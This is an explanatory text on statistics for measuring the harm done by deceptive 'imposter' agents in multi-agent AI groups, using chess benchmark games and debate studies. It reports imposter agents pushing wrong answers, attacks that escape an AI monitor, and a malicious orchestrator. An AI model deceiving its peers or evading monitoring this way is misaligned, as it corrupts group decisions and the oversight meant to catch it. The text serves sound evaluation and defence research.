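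The mean is more stable here, but 20 games are too few to estimate it well. By the earlier estimate for unrelated games, the difference between two means has a standard error of about 182 centipawns. The 31 centipawns between the two imposters and the 30.5 gained by showing the report are both much smaller than that. For normally distributed results, the standard error of a difference between medians would be about 25 percent larger, or 228, and it can be larger still when few games finish near the median. So the changes of 168.5 and 315 in the medians are not convincing either. The games do not show which imposter was worse, or whether the report helped.

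The evidence is stronger where the mean and median agree. Expelling flagged agents raised the median by 546.5 centipawns and the mean by 280. In those games, the same agent was the imposter throughout, instead of a new one each turn, but this should matter little to teammates who remember nothing from earlier turns. Each imposter also lowered both the mean and the median by at least 314 centipawns compared with the honest group.

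The median and the mean are both worth reporting. The median describes a typical game. The mean is more useful if damage adds up across games, as it would if each centipawn stood for money, because a few disasters then matter as much as many small losses with the same total.

### A joint test that includes thinking

Le Mercier and colleagues also compare each group with the honest group in a single test of four measures. Three, including the best-move rate, concern the quality of play. The fourth is the number of thinking tokens (pieces of text a model writes for itself before answering) that the agents use when they vote.

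Testing the four measures jointly gives one chance of a false alarm instead of four. But the resulting statistic, T², grows when two groups differ on any of the measures, whether the change is for the better or the worse. If the four measures were uncorrelated, T² would be the sum of the squared differences, with each difference expressed in standard errors. A difference of four standard errors in thinking tokens would then add 16 to T², even if both groups played identical chess. For comparison, the group that expelled the later imposter had a T² of 14.4 over all four measures.

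The amount of thinking does change a lot between conditions. With the later imposter, showing the agents the detector's report raised their thinking from 200 to 333 tokens per vote. This is not surprising, since they had more to read and consider. The token count doesn't measure whether they chose better moves.

A significant result on the joint test can be misleading. The test separates the warned group without an imposter from the honest group, yet the warned group found the best move slightly more often, in 66.6 percent of turns compared with 65.2 percent. Its mean final evaluation was 111.5 centipawns lower, so it may still have played worse overall, but the test cannot establish that. Part of the 14.4 for the group that expelled the imposter may come from better play, since that group found the best move in 73.9 percent of turns.

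Even the comparison of best-move rates depends on the method of averaging. When each game has the same weight, the rate is 66.6 percent for the warned group and 65.2 percent for the honest one. The order reverses when each move has the same weight, with 66.9 percent for the warned group and 69.1 percent for the honest one. The honest group's short games probably explain the reversal. If 14 of its games contributed 20 moves each, the other six contributed only 34 in total, but averaging by game gives those 34 moves 30 percent of the weight. Both of the honest group's averages would be consistent with a best-move rate of about 71 percent in the full-length games and 51 percent in the short ones.

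An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing the quality of play on its own and reporting thinking tokens separately, as a measure of effort or expense.

### An honest group that lost more than one with an imposter

The honest group that saw the detector's report before voting lost 37.9 centipawns per move, more than the 33.9 lost by the group with the early imposter. It lost 17.2 more than the ordinary honest group, with a 95 percent interval from 4.9 to 30.5.

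Although the interval excludes zero, it does not establish that the report made the agents play worse. Worst-tier moves account for 71 percent of the difference, and the agents had nearly always settled on those moves before the report appeared. At the typical loss for that tier, about ten such moves out of 398 would be enough to produce that share. Without them, the difference would be around 5 centipawns per move. Some agents did misread the report, taking a low imposter probability as a sign that a teammate was good at chess, and gave up their own choice to follow the majority.

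If the report did not cause most of the difference, chance may have. Le Mercier and colleagues ran 14 conditions for their benchmark. Comparing the other 13 with one honest group, using 95 percent intervals, would produce an average of 0.65 false alarms even if all the groups were equally good.

Timing could also explain the difference. The honest group's results were already in the first version of the paper, from May 2026, while the records of the group that saw the report are dated September. The agents ran on a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google hosts and could have changed in the meantime. An update that made the model play slightly differently would look like an effect of the report.

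The same doubt applies to the later imposter, which belongs to the same round of experiments. Its group lost 39.9 centipawns per move, 19.2 more than the original honest group but only 2.0 more than the honest group that saw the report. The medians still differ widely, at −284.5 compared with +93. Even so, an evaluator could defend either 19.2 or 2.0 as the later imposter's harm per move, and only a new set of honest games played alongside the imposter's would settle which is right.

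The early imposter's figure of 13.2 centipawns per move is also uncertain. If its interval were as wide as the one for the group that saw the report, it would run from about zero to 26.

### Why to resample games instead of moves

Evaluators often calculate such intervals with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample from the original results, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95 percent of the differences.

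The evaluator could resample single moves or whole games. Moves in the same game are not independent, because one bad move can lead to a series of difficult positions and some openings are harder than others. Resampling moves ignores this and treats each group as about 400 independent moves instead of 20 games. If losses in the same game have a correlation of 0.1, the average over 20-move games has a variance 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as it would with independent moves, so the correct interval is 1.7 times as wide as the one from resampling moves.

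Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, resampled by game for this reason when they compared two models that predict human moves. Their intervals stayed narrow because they had almost 1.5 million positions. With 20 games, the choice of resampling unit can determine whether an interval includes zero.

Le Mercier and colleagues also used games as the unit when they compared the honest group with the single agent. They calculated the average loss in each game and applied a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between paired games by size. The p-value was 0.033, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3 percent of the time if the two were equally good. A rank test prevents one disastrous game from dominating the result, but it also gives little extra weight to disasters, which may be the damage the evaluator is looking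 for.

### A procedure for reporting harm

An evaluator can prevent most of these problems by making a few decisions before the first game.

1. **Name one main outcome.** For the quality of decisions, a good choice is the difference in mean loss per move. The plan should also fix the engine settings, the caps, the number of games and whether each move or each game has equal weight. Final evaluation, best-move rate and the share of large errors can follow as secondary outcomes.
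2. **Pair the games.** Both groups should play the same openings with the same colours. They should also play in the same period, taking turns, so that a change in the model affects both.
3. **Resample whole games.** For each repetition of the bootstrap, draw openings with replacement and keep both groups' games from every opening drawn. Then recalculate the difference from all the moves in those games.
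4. **Give the mean and the median, each with an interval.** A plot of every game's final evaluation shows whether the results split into good and bad games. If the mean and the median lead to different conclusions, the report should include both and leave the question open.
5. **Show the largest losses.** For each one, list the position, the best move, the move played and who argued for it. Then recalculate the difference without these moves to show how much depends on them.

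The last step should not replace the main result, because if an imposter does its damage through three or four blunders, removing them hides the harm. But readers should know when a verdict depends on so few moves, so they can check whether the imposter actually pushed for those moves.

An evaluator would need about 66 games per group to bring two standard errors of the difference in mean final evaluation down to 200 centipawns. This again assumes that results vary as much as the single agent's and that pairing does not reduce the standard error. If results from the same opening had a correlation of 0.5, 33 games per group would be enough. Le Mercier and colleagues spent around $1,100 on model calls to generate their benchmark, which contains 484 games with four agents, or a little over two dollars per game. At that price, 66 games for each of two groups would cost about $300.

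## Measuring harm on questions with right and wrong answers

Many studies of imposters in AI groups use questions with an answer key instead of chess. If a right answer has a decision cost of 0 and a wrong answer has a cost of 1, the imposter's harm is the error rate with the imposter minus the error rate without it.

### Equal errors and lucky guesses

Scoring answers only as right or wrong ignores how serious each error is. An imposter that concentrated on a few dangerous questions, such as those about drug doses, could therefore do great damage while barely raising the error rate. The evaluator can give dangerous errors more weight, but someone has to choose the weights before the test.

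Guessing also hides some of the harm. If an agent knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and guesses among *k* options on the rest, it can expect an accuracy of

*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*.

Suppose an agent knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and guesses on the rest, and an imposter confuses it into guessing on 20 of those 60 as well. With ten options per question, its expected score falls from 64 to 46. With two options, it falls only from 80 to 70, because half of the new guesses succeed on average. Dividing the fall by 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options, gives the 20 lost answers in both cases.

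This correction works only if confused agents guess. An agent that adopts the imposter's wrong answer has no chance of being right, so its losses need no correction.

The number of options also determines whether an agent can lose the right answer without following the imposter. On a yes-or-no question where the imposter argues for the wrong answer, every agent that gets the question wrong gives the imposter's answer. With ten options, an agent can abandon the right answer and choose one that nobody recommended.

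### Four outcomes between rounds

In a typical debate, the agents first answer alone, then read one another's answers and answer again. Between two rounds, an honest agent can keep a right answer, keep a wrong one, change a right answer to a wrong one, or change a wrong answer to a right one.

Suppose an honest agent answers 100 questions and gets 70 right before it reads anyone else's answers. It then discusses the questions with an imposter. In a separate run, it discusses the same questions with an honest peer instead.

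| | With the imposter | With the honest peer |
|---|---|---|
| Stays right | 58 | 66 |
| Right to wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong to right | 9 | 12 |
| Stays wrong | 21 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 67 | 78 |

The agent's accuracy is 78 after discussion with the honest peer and 67 after discussion with the imposter, so the harm is 11 points. Counting changes of answer would not measure this harm, because many of the changes are improvements. The agent makes 21 changes with the imposter and 16 with the honest peer. Comparing the agent's accuracy before and after the discussion with the imposter would show a fall of only 3 points, because it leaves out the 8 points the agent would have gained from an honest peer.

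The four outcomes also show where the harm comes from. With the imposter, the agent loses 12 − 4 = 8 more right answers and makes 12 − 9 = 3 fewer corrections.

Some answers change by chance, which can lower accuracy even with no imposter present. If the questions had two options and the agent reversed 20 of its answers at random, it would lose 14 right answers on average and gain only 6, because most of its original answers were right. Its score would fall from 70 to 62.

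### From agreement to the four outcomes

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured both the group's accuracy and the other agents' agreement with the imposter. Three agents debated for three rounds and settled the answer by majority vote. One, the imposter, defended an assigned wrong answer throughout. The researchers used 100 questions from each of four datasets and ran each test five times. They expected a successful imposter to lower the group's accuracy between the first round and the last, while raising the share of other agents that gave its answer.

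GPT-3.5 fitted this pattern. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, its accuracy fell by 29.6 points and its agreement with the imposter rose by 27.5. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU fell by 6 points, but its agreement with the imposter also fell, by 10 points. On a set of medical exam questions, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points and its agreement by 4.7. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the imposter was failing. Agents can abandon a right answer without adopting the imposter's, although changes this small on 100 questions may be partly due to chance.

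On a set of legal questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.8 points during the debate. But the first-round vote already included the imposter's wrong answer, and an honest group might have improved more, so this gain does not show that the imposter was harmless. Amayuelas and colleagues compared final accuracy with that of groups without an imposter and found that it was lower for every model, though GPT-4o was the most resistant.

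Sorting answers into the four outcomes helps explain such changes. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) did this with honest agents' answers in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. Three agents answered each question alone and then revised their answers four times. In the main experiment, two Llama 3.1 70B agents worked on 262 hard mathematics problems with one of three partners: another Llama agent, an honest agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, or an imposter running on the same OpenAI model. They ran everything three times. The table shows how the answers changed after the agents first read one another's, and the agents' accuracy at the start and end of the debate.

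| Third agent | Answers changed | Changed from wrong to right | Right at the start | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama agent | 12.3% | 1.3% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| Honest gpt-oss agent | 42.2% | 27.3% | 43.8% | 71.1% |
| Imposter | 44.2% | 4.4% | 43.7% | 21.8% |

The Llama agents changed their answers about equally often with the honest gpt-oss agent and with the imposter, but made six times as many corrections with the honest one. Their final accuracy was 49.3 points lower with the imposter than with the honest agent, but only 20 points lower than in a group of three Llama agents. The 49.3-point figure measures the harm if someone has turned a trusted gpt-oss agent into an imposter, and the 20-point figure applies if the imposter replaced another Llama agent.

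### When a rate of harmful changes misleads

In the experiment by Nilayam and colleagues, final accuracy was about half as high with the imposter as with a third Llama agent, because the Llama agents changed their answers far more often. Changes that ended in a wrong answer rose from 11.0 to 39.8 percent of all answers. Nilayam and colleagues mainly report the share of changes that end in a wrong answer, which was almost the same with the third Llama agent (89.1 percent) and the imposter (90.0 percent). That measure does not include how often agents change their answers.

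The researchers added a second measure, the flip rate, because the first rate had little room to rise. Among the questions that all the honest agents answered correctly at first, the flip rate is the share on which at least one of them was wrong at the end. It rose from 13.6 to 30.8 percent when one of three Llama agents was an imposter, while the share of changes ending in a wrong answer fell slightly. But the flip rate counts only losses, so an evaluator still needs final accuracy to see whether corrections made up for them.

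Another difficulty is that Nilayam and colleagues count a change from one wrong answer to another as harmful, although it doesn't increase a cost that depends only on whether the answer is right. Their figures for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how much this matters. In that test, the honest agents ran on a small Llama model, and unreadable answers were too rare to affect the calculation.

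With an honest peer, 10.8 percent of answers changed from wrong to right in the first revision, but accuracy rose by only 3.6 points, so 7.2 percent must have changed from right to wrong. With an imposter, 6.4 percent changed from wrong to right and accuracy fell by 6.0 points, so 12.4 percent must have changed from right to wrong. The table separates these losses from changes between wrong answers.

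| | Honest peer | Imposter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 10.8% | 6.4% |
| Right to wrong | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 24.9% | 29.8% |

Agents changed to a wrong answer 10.1 points more often with the imposter, but nearly half of that difference came from agents that were already wrong. After this revision, accuracy was 9.9 points lower with the imposter. Of that difference, 5.2 points came from agents abandoning right answers, 4.4 from agents failing to correct wrong ones, and 0.3 from a small difference in starting accuracy.

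The choice of measure can change a practical decision. Nilayam and colleagues calculated how likely a new peer would have to be an imposter before adding it did more harm than good. Using the share of changes that end in a wrong answer, they arrived at 98.4 percent for the large Llama agents and 76.5 percent for the small ones. Final accuracy gives much lower limits. For the large agents, an honest peer raises accuracy from 41.8 to 71.1 percent and an imposter lowers it to 21.8, so the limit is

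(71.1 − 41.8) / (71.1 − 21.8) = 59 percent.

The same calculation for the small agents gives a limit of 34 percent. An operator who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the new peer is an imposter should therefore leave it out of the small agents' group, although they would add it based on the original figure. Both calculations treat losing a right answer and gaining one as equally important, and the limits would be lower if losses were worse.

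An imposter can also change many answers without changing the total number of right ones. In another test, all three agents ran on GPT-4.1. The honest agents finished with 1,173 right answers whether or not the third agent was an imposter. But 78 answers were right only without the imposter, and another 78 were right only with it. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that the imposter blocked some corrections and also kept the agents from talking themselves out of right answers. But ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern. Running the honest group twice and counting the answers that differ would show how many differences to expect by chance.

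The imposter sometimes fails to give a wrong answer. One that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no readable answer in 24 percent of first rounds. For some analyses, Nilayam and colleagues therefore kept only the questions on which the imposter began with a wrong answer. The result is then the effect of an imposter that works as intended, not the average effect of having it in the group. The evaluator also has to select the same questions for the honest group, or one group's questions may be harder.

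### What discussion adds to a vote

An evaluator can find out how much of the damage comes from discussion by comparing a debate with a vote in which the agents never read one another's answers. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using groups with no imposter. All three agents in a group tried to answer correctly, but zero to three of them had read a false passage pointing to a wrong answer. For each debate, the researchers also took a majority vote of three independent answers from the same model, with the same number of false passages.

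With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a vote without debate. On ETHICS, a set of moral judgements with two possible answers, debate followed by a vote was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models tested. Two uninformed agents that both have the right answer will always outvote a misinformed one, but in a debate the misinformed agent can change their minds first.

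Debate helped when most of the agents were misinformed. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points more accurate than the independent vote for two of the models. The third model improved on only some tasks. When no agents were misinformed, debate and voting were about equally accurate in nearly every comparison.

These results come from 98 to 183 questions per task, all with passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading. Any mistakes by the judges affected only the choice of passages, because the debates were scored against an answer key. Randomly selected passages would probably have done less damage.

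Becker and colleagues also counted how often the uninformed agents changed their answers to match someone else's. These agents switched to the misinformed agent's answer 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate, and to an uninformed peer's 0.03 to 0.15 times. The misinformed agent also disagreed with the others far more often, which gave them more opportunities to switch, so the higher counts don't show that it was more persuasive. When an uninformed agent disagreed with someone, it was no more likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer than another dissenter's.

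An evaluator who counts the agents an imposter wins over should therefore divide that count by the number of disagreements. Misinformed agents like these could also serve as the sincere but misled control suggested for GAMBIT.

### Wrong results without persuasion

An imposter can change the group's answer without persuading any honest agent. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents on 100 factual questions. Each agent answered, read the other answers and replied again. Another model, called the orchestrator, then read the final replies and wrote the group's answer without holding a vote.

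When three of the five agents were imposters pushing the same wrong answer, the group got wrong 28.30 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without them. But only 3.26 percent of the honest agents that were right at first changed to a wrong answer, the highest figure in any condition. These percentages match 15 questions out of 53 and three honest agents out of 92. If those are the underlying numbers, honest agents changing their answers can explain at most three of the 15 wrong results.

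One question asked which film ranked first in a table of worldwide box-office earnings, and the right answer was *Avatar*. Three imposters answered *Avengers: Endgame*. Both honest agents began with *Avatar*, but after reading the other answers, one called the evidence inconclusive and the other ambiguous. Neither accepted *Endgame*, but the orchestrator chose it because a majority of the agents had named it.

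The compliance rate on this question was zero, yet the group adopted the imposters' answer and the decision cost was 1. An evaluator should record answers such as "inconclusive" separately. Counting them as unchanged would hide that the honest agents had stopped defending the right answer, and counting them as votes for *Endgame* would exaggerate how well the imposters persuaded the honest agents.

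The harm imposters can do depends heavily on the decision rule. Under a majority vote, three imposters with the same answer would have won every time without persuading anyone. The orchestrator rejected that answer on most questions, apparently by weighing the evidence in the replies. A single imposter among five agents could not have won a vote alone, but it changed the result on 14.81 percent of the questions. When Liu and colleagues gave the orchestrator malicious instructions instead, it ignored the agents' replies and every result was wrong.

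The 28.30 percent counts only answers that changed from right to wrong, so the net loss of accuracy is smaller if the group also corrected some wrong answers. Some of the changes may also be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues gave the three compromised agents other goals, such as making the group use more computing time, the group lost only 1.89 to 3.77 percent of its right answers. Chance and general disruption therefore probably explain little of the 28.30 percent. With about 53 questions, the 95 percent interval around the 28.30 percent runs from roughly 18 to 42 percent.

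The main tests used GPT-4o for every agent and for the orchestrator. With newer models, three imposters did much less damage. The group lost 6.90 percent of its right answers with GPT-5 and 3.28 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

### Following without additional errors

As in GAMBIT, an imposter that has to judge the options for itself can argue for the right one by mistake. In *MADBench*, an imposter that had chosen its own target began a debate by naming *Avatar*, the correct answer, so following it at that point would not have harmed the group.

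Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, avoided this problem in their main experiment. For each question, they chose one wrong option at random and assigned it to the imposter. Three honest agents debated the imposter for three rounds, on 400 multiple-choice questions with three runs each. Only the honest agents' final answers counted in the majority vote, so the imposter could affect the result only by changing their answers.

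The researchers sorted the votes into three categories: a majority for the assigned wrong option, a majority for the right answer, and a third for votes that favored another wrong option or produced no majority. With the imposter, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9 to 25.4 percent, and majority-vote accuracy fell from 69.1 to 25.6 percent.

The rate at which the group adopted the imposter's answer overstates the harm, even though that answer was always wrong. Ju and colleagues report that in 68.5 percent of debates the group chose the imposter's assigned option and an AI monitor failed to identify the imposter. The adoption rate was therefore at least 68.5 percent, and at most 74.4 percent because the group was right in the other 25.6 percent. The harm was the drop in accuracy from 69.1 to 25.6 percent, or 43.5 points.

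The adoption rate is so much higher because the honest agents would have been wrong on about 31 percent of the questions anyway. When the imposter moves them from one wrong option to another, it raises the adoption rate without adding an error. This may still do harm if some wrong options are more dangerous than others, but a measure that scores answers only as right or wrong cannot detect it.

The share of successes that escape the monitor has a different weakness, because it combines harm with concealment. In the researchers' tests, one earlier attack reduced the honest agents' accuracy to 42.8 percent but scored only 20.8 percent on this measure, because the monitor often identified the imposter. Another reduced accuracy only to 53.5 percent but scored 36.9 percent. Using this measure to compare damage would therefore rank the less harmful attack higher.

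Ju and colleagues also trained the honest agents to resist the imposter's arguments. These agents scored 71.3 percent without an imposter and 68.8 percent with one, so the harm fell from 43.5 points to 2.5. As with the warned groups in GAMBIT, the right baseline is a group with the same training and no imposter. Subtracting 68.8 from the untrained group's 68.9 would put the harm at only 0.1 points, because the training also made the agents slightly more accurate.

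### More opponents and accuracy below chance

Harm does not always grow evenly with the number of imposters. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make the final decision after reading the answers and reasons of five peers, of whom zero to five argued for a wrong answer. Most of the models they tested withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed once there were three. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest model described, fell steadily from the first such peer onwards.

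A test with a single imposter could therefore show almost no harm in a group that would fail badly with three. Averaging over different numbers of imposters would also hide the sudden drop, so an evaluator should report accuracy for each number separately.

Adding an opponent in this experiment also removes an honest peer. With five opponents, the deciding agent receives no honest advice. Losing that advice cannot by itself explain the collapse, because agents with five honest peers did about as well as agents with no peers, or slightly better. But honest peers may help by contradicting the opponents. To separate these effects, an evaluator could remove honest peers without replacing them, or add opponents while keeping the number of honest peers the same.

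The evaluator should also keep message length the same in the imposter and comparison groups. When Ko and colleagues let a single opponent write three paragraphs instead of one sentence, accuracy fell on most tasks. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points on social bias questions where the text gave enough information to answer. If an imposter writes more than the honest peer in the comparison group, some of the measured harm may come from length alone.

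With all five peers against it, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing even on questions with ten options. On a yes-or-no question, an agent that is merely confused should still be right about half the time. Accuracy well below the guessing rate therefore suggests that an agent's peers are steering it towards wrong answers. Accuracy at or above that rate does not rule out steering, since an agent may follow its opponents on some questions and answer the rest correctly.
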